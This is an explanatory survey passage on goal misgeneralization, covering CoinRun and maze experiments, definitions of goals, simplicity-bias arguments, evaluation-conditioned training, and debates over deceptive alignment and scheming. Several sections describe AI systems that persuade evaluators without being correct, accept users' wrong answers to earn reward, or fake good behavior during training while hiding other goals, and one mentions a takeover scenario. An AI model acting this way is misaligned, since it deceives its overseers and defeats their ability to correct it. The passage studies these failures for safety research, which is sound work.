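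Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is entirely correct, so it is a different problem from a wrongly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which the feedback itself favored unintended behavior: AI systems became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system with a wrong reward scores well on that reward while doing something unintended, whereas a system that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on the reward used to train it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems, if developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly.

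### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it with the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

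They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place on some of the training levels. Moving it on 2% of levels greatly improved the outcome, and moving it more often helped further. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

In a second game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It still relied on location when the cheese's position had varied within a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when the region was quite large. In another version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. This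 preference for color over shape fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that color is easier to decode than shape even in untrained networks.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys are not obviously simpler to recognize than chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest instead that the agent learned to collect keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward, so that goal gives more frequent feedback. Training on labeled photographs has no equivalent difference in how often feedback arrives.

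### What counts as a goal

To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behavior. Let $\tau$ be a record of the agent's states and actions. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward $R$, and the other is that it follows some fixed rule $d$ that pursues nothing. Weighting each possibility by its prior probability $\eta$ gives

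$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{device}}$. In a small grid world, the formula gave a 99.99% probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments grow. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not specify how low the reward must be.

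In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. (This Shah is not the first author of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*.) They call a model capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

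Their examples come from quite different systems:

| System | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a grid world with monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields |
| Agent in a grid world with trees | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible |
| Gopher, a language model, doing arithmetic | Ask only for values it needs, then answer | Ask at least one question, then answer |
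| Agent visiting colored spheres | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow its partner |
| InstructGPT, a language model | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when this is harmful |

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned the arithmetic task from ten examples in its prompt, each with exactly two unknown values. Given the sum 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6. The sphere agent had trained with a partner that knew the right order. When paired with a partner that always chose wrong spheres, it followed that partner and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. The InstructGPT example is uncertain because its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded harmful answers. Shah, Varma and colleagues say they designed many of the examples to show the failure, so the examples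 provide little information about how common it is.

### The argument from simplicity

Simplicity bias turns these demonstrations into a prediction about future systems. Written as premises, the argument is:

1. The training data fit several goals, some of them unintended.
2. Training selects the simplest goal that fits.
3. An unintended goal is simpler than the intended one.
4. The intended goal is then absent from the trained system, not merely outweighed.

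The conclusion is that capable systems will tend to pursue unintended goals. The first three premises are enough to establish this, because a system also pursues the wrong goal when the intended one is present but outweighed. The claim that the intended goal is absent matters for how hard the failure is to correct.

### Whether the data fit several goals

In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" always lead to the same place. Natural data are rarely so ambiguous. Waterbirds and MultiNLI, for example, both contain exceptions to their spurious correlations. But an exception helps only if the network learns a rule from it, and networks trained on Waterbirds memorized many of the exceptions instead.

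*You Are What You Eat* (2025) also argues that human values involve many special cases and subtle distinctions, so a model may learn a simpler approximation even when the training data allow only one perfectly aligned solution. The linear model of Puli and colleagues, which underused the one input that predicted the label perfectly, is a small example.

Shah, Varma and colleagues give a more general reason to expect ambiguity, since many facts never change during training. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers" both fitted the data. During the pandemic, an assistant with the first goal would keep booking restaurants and might mislead her about the risk of infection. No developer can vary every such fact in advance, so it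 is hard to dispute that the training data for widely used systems will fit more than one goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their argument cannot be used to predict which goal a system will learn.

### Whether training selects the simplest goal

Constructed datasets provide strong evidence that training prefers simple solutions, since four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. But simplicity does not always decide which feature a network learns. Hermann and colleagues' networks preferred the more available of two features, even when neither was simpler. The optimizer, learning rate and activation function also changed which feature networks learned. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* identifies several tasks where activation functions that favor more complex solutions outperform ReLU.

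The evidence better fits a weaker premise, that training tends to select the goal most available to a particular model. That version risks being circular, because "available" could just mean "likely to be learned". In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith warns against the same mistake with simplicity. If "simpler" only means "more probable beforehand", simplicity explains nothing. Lovering and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how easily a model learned each feature alone, then testing which one it used when both were present. The equivalent for goals would be to train agents on each candidate goal separately and compare how much experience they need to learn it.

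*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states the role of simplicity more exactly. A policy's regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable one. In theory, a policy with extra regret $\delta G$ can still be favored if it is simpler than the optimal policy by more than $C\,\delta G$, where $C$ sets how much simplicity is needed to offset each unit of regret. The paper calls goal misgeneralization "arguably an example" of this trade-off. In one of its training runs, in a simplified cheese maze, stopping at an intermediate checkpoint would have left the agent with the wrong goal. A simple goal may thus be a temporary stage in training, like the easy features in *Complexity Matters*, which delayed the hard ones but did not block them.

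Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest training several models and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. This safeguard is weaker when training strongly favors one solution, because models that share a wrong goal would not disagree about it. In the 2020 experiments with a noisy linear feature and slabs, ensembles of up to ten networks all misclassified the same examples.

### Whether the unintended goal is simpler

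The evidence does not support a general rule that unintended goals are simpler than intended ones, because which goal is simpler depends heavily on the starting weights. Networks trained from random weights learned digits more easily than photographs, and negation words more easily than the relation between two sentences. With pretraining, DeBERTa-Large represented that relation better than negation, a frozen ImageNet network relied mainly on photographs, and RoBERTa-base often favored grammar over sentence length. But RoBERTa-base still favored title case over grammar on the same kind of test, the base version of GPT-3 favored the type of text over the intended relation, and Llama 3.1-8B learned to answer "A" instead of solving problems.

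Langosco and colleagues' agents do fit the premise, but they learned from the games alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many known examples depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. This is a good reason not to extrapolate directly from the games, but a weaker reason to expect a model to learn the right goal, because a model can know the right answer and not act on it, as Qwen2.5-3B did when it always answered A.

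Some people defend the premise by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored genetic fitness, yet people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Langosco and colleagues use this to illustrate how simpler goals with more frequent feedback can replace a difficult one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect current training methods to produce AI systems with preferences very unlike human ones, also use the analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes their use of it and objects that their argument is not based on evidence. The results on features suggest a narrower objection, that fine-tuning begins with a model that already represents many human concepts, whereas evolution did not begin with a brain that already represented the concept of fitness.

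### Whether the intended goal is absent

The evidence that the intended goal is absent comes mainly from constructed data. When digits matched the label perfectly, networks trained from random weights barely represented the difference between cars and trucks. Hermann and Lampinen's networks also failed to represent the hard feature in binary strings when they were not using it. On natural data, refitting the final layer recovered most of the lost worst-group accuracy for birds and hair color, and a good part of it for toxic comments. A few results are in between. Fine-tuning on noisy labels weakened the bird features of pretrained networks, and it is unclear whether full fine-tuning erased the photograph features in Trivedi and colleagues' networks or only made the final layer stop using them.

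The claim also fits poorly with Shah, Varma and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. A system meets it only if a little tuning would make the system perform the intended task. If training had removed everything an agent needs to recognize a coin, the agent would have to relearn how from scratch, and they would call the result a failure of capability. Severe feature suppression would therefore tend to rule out goal misgeneralization in their sense.

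In CoinRun itself, the evidence is mixed. Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. A visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates, but a map of the pixels that influenced them highlighted both the coin and the wall. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained with the coin always at the right, then continued learning on levels with moved coins and no reward information, and went on to generalize correctly. The agent may already have represented the coin separately from the end of the level, or may have learned to do so from the new levels. A probe for the coin before the additional training could distinguish these explanations.

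If a system has learned the intended goal but an unintended goal outweighs it, correcting the system may take as little work as the refit on Waterbirds. However, the developer would need to already suspect what the unintended goal is in order to balance the data against it.

### Human concepts and the grader's approval

People have opposite expectations about how pretraining affects the goals a model learns. Optimists expect that a language model already represents concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, so the intended goal may be the easiest one to learn. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. If human feedback is nearly right, the intended behavior may be the simplest explanation of it, and the model may then ignore the occasional mistakes. They cite earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed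 labels became more accurate than the weaker model. The strong model did even better if it had first trained on unlabeled material related to the task, which suggests that a more familiar concept is easier to recover from noisy labels. Wheaton is similarly optimistic about models that first learn from large amounts of text and then learn to follow directions within ethical limits, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

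The pessimistic reply is that a pretrained model also represents what a grader would approve of. Harris and colleagues describe this using an earlier distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answer whenever the judge is right, so correct feedback cannot distinguish them.

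Incorrect feedback separates "what is true" from "what the grader approves", but it favors the second. On Waterbirds, the exceptions to the correlation between bird and background were evidence that the label depended on the bird. When a grader makes a predictable mistake, the exceptions are evidence that the feedback depends on what the grader approves. In Ye and colleagues' terms, the core feature (truth) is then noisier than the spurious one (approval), and fine-tuning weakened the core feature under that condition. More data of the same kind would not help. Random mistakes are less harmful, because no simple rule predicts them.

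Cotra holds a strong form of this view in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She expects that training ever more powerful agents on human feedback and automated rewards would eventually lead to a takeover, even if developers test for unintended behavior and change the training to remove it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) rely more directly on simplicity bias in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that it favors shortcuts and that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are correct, so however large models and datasets become, there will still be inputs that distinguish the correct predictors from those that only fit the data. Some such inputs surely will remain, but this does not imply that errors stay equally common or that they form a coherent goal. For example, CLIP still used the carton watermark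 somewhat, but much less than a ResNet-50 did.

### Telling a model how good its feedback is

Harris and colleagues also tested a way to separate the two goals without correcting the feedback. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes who is judging the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training data. The method is meant to teach the model how answers depend on the judge, so that it can extend this pattern to an ideal judge.

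In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political responses written from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt named the point of view. The researchers then prompted the model for an unbiased point of view, and another model rated whether its answers treated both sides evenly.

| Model | Rated even-handed |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% |
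| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels thus prevented a little under half of the damage from the biased data. The shuffled labels are an important control because they show that extra text in the prompt was not enough. However, the model that rated the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data, so it may have favored that model's style.

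A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5. If these amounts were evenly spread, accepting wrong answers also earned 1 on average, so without labels, "check the sum" and "always agree" earned about the same reward. A label that gave the amount made checking worthwhile, because the model could earn more by accepting wrong answers only when the amount was above 1.

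For the test, the label described a judge who gave no credit for agreeing with mistakes, a setting outside the training range. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the results varied widely, as the model learned to use the label in only six of the nine training runs and kept the original model's habit of agreeing in the other three.

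A 7-billion-parameter model can almost certainly add two digits, so it probably had the knowledge, and the training determined whether it used it. This supports the view that the intended behavior is present but outweighed. Both experiments are small, and in both the researchers knew what was wrong with the feedback and could describe it in a label, which is impossible for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

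### The cost of pointing at a goal

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, makes a simplicity argument that assumes developers have trained on situations varied enough for the model to understand the intended goal completely, so it does not depend on that goal being absent. In CoinRun, this would mean moving the coin until only coin-seeking works. Several kinds of model would then behave perfectly in training. One has the intended goal built in. Another has a pointer, an instruction to pursue the intended goal as represented in its knowledge of the world. A third has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well only so that training will not change that goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming.

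Hubinger supposes that all of these models need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in how much information it takes to specify their goals. Building in a complex goal takes a lot of information. A pointer to the goal takes less, but it still has to identify exactly the right thing. A schemer's goal can be anything, including something as simple as gold coins, so its advantage grows as the intended goal becomes more complex. However, a schemer needs more computation because it has to keep working out what behavior training rewards. Hubinger considers this a real but weak obstacle because he thinks models that generalize well tend to use simple algorithms rather than fast ones.

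Hubinger begins with a constructed example in which a network learns color instead of shape. It supports the idea that training consistently favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. It provides little support for his ranking of goals, because a network can learn color without representing shape well, whereas the models he considers all represent the intended goal. Evidence of feature suppression therefore neither supports nor weakens his argument.

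Carlsmith asks how many parameters a schemer could save compared with a model that has the intended goal. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would have to represent honesty too, because scheming requires information about what the trainers want. It therefore saves only the parameters that point to honesty as the goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-digit binary address can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per digit, pointing to the intended goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model. Carlsmith presents this only as a rough intuition.

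Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how training selects for simplicity. If training favors simple goals because they free up parameters for other uses, the advantage is negligible. If the probability of training finding a solution halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, a 50-bit gap makes the intended goal about $10^{15}$ times less likely. Hubinger counts in bits for this reason, and says that a gap of 10 bits might be manageable while 10,000 would be far worse.

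If the theory of Marty and colleagues applied to goals, training data could quickly outweigh a 50-bit difference in complexity. Encoding the errors of an unintended goal that gave the wrong answer in 2% of training examples would take about 0.14 bits per example, so after about 350 examples those errors would take as many bits as the intended goal's extra complexity. A schemer makes no errors in training, so no amount of data would count against it. The calculation is therefore reassuring about goals like "go right", which exceptions can expose, but not about scheming.

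### Counting possible goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Many different goals could motivate a model to scheme, while only a few lead to good behavior for its own sake, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. The functions that fit those problems but fail on others vastly outnumber the ones that add correctly, yet trained networks do generalize to new problems. They argue that counting fails because it assumes every possibility is equally likely.

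Belrose and Pope raise the same objection to the argument from simplicity. A network that gives one constant answer outside its training data is in a sense simpler than one that keeps adding correctly, but training does not produce it. They also argue that what researchers know about the functions neural networks tend to learn counts against scheming. For example, a small change in a network's input tends to change its output only a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on seeing a subtle sign that nobody was watching. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

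In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes answers that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. A shorter specification leaves more of a program free to vary, so more programs contain it. Counting programs therefore already favors simple functions, and does not predict that networks will fail to generalize. Another comment cites CoinRun as evidence against the pessimists. Agents learned to seek the coin when it had been moved in only a small share of training levels, even though a vast number of strange goals would also fit those levels.

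The feature experiments support Belrose and Pope's objection to arguments that count possible outcomes without weighting them by likelihood. Training does not select at random among the rules that fit the data, and repeated runs usually lead to the same one. But the favored rule is not reliably the intended one, so their remark that deep learning generalizes "the way humans want" is too strong when the data fit more than one rule. BERT's reliance on shared words is one counterexample. The dispute continues in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), which re-examines the step from "most possible goals are incompatible with our survival" to "we will probably get one of those".

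### A goal is not an input feature

Applying results about features to goals assumes that a network can represent, use or lose a goal the way it can a feature such as the shape of a bird. Belrose and Pope dispute this. They regard a goal as a description of behavior, and what a network learns as a collection of habits that different situations trigger. They also argue that a component that looks like a goal may not govern what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a classifier to pick the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching harder would lead the planner to plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than to schemes for preventing lawsuits.

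Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind inside their CoinRun agent. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall where the coin used to be, which suggests the goal "reach the wall". But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It would have stopped there if it had acted on the critic's estimates. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the same reward. Decoding "wall" from the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behavior, so decodability is a less reliable guide to goals than to features.

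On Waterbirds, better pretrained features usually raised worst-group accuracy, but greater competence could also be harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by combining a model of the world with a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, so methods that normally improve generalization could make the outcome worse.

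### Agents that change their own data

An agent's actions partly determine what it experiences next, whereas a network's predictions don't change the photographs in Waterbirds. An agent can therefore create the situations in which two goals call for different actions. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where shields protected it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem because the agent then experienced the world without monsters.

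In the tree-chopping world, the agent kept learning throughout, and trees grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward, so nothing in its experience distinguished "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, it drove the trees to extinction and could not recover. The agent got the data that would have corrected its goal only after it had overharvested.

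Feedback from an agent's own failures can also help if the failures are reversible and training continues. An agent that runs past a moved coin earns no reward, which counts against "go right". Developers can seek out such cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that aims to reduce an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible reward, instead of maximizing its average reward. Levels where two goals call for different behavior would then matter even if rare, as small groups do in group DRO. The method requires a training environment that contains such levels or can generate them.

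Mishra and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment is closer to current AI systems than these games are, because it began with pretrained language models. But each task ended with a single answer, so the models could not change the problems they faced next. A closer test would give a pretrained agent a long task in which two goals earn the same reward, let its actions affect what it encounters, and measure both goals in its representation before and after training.
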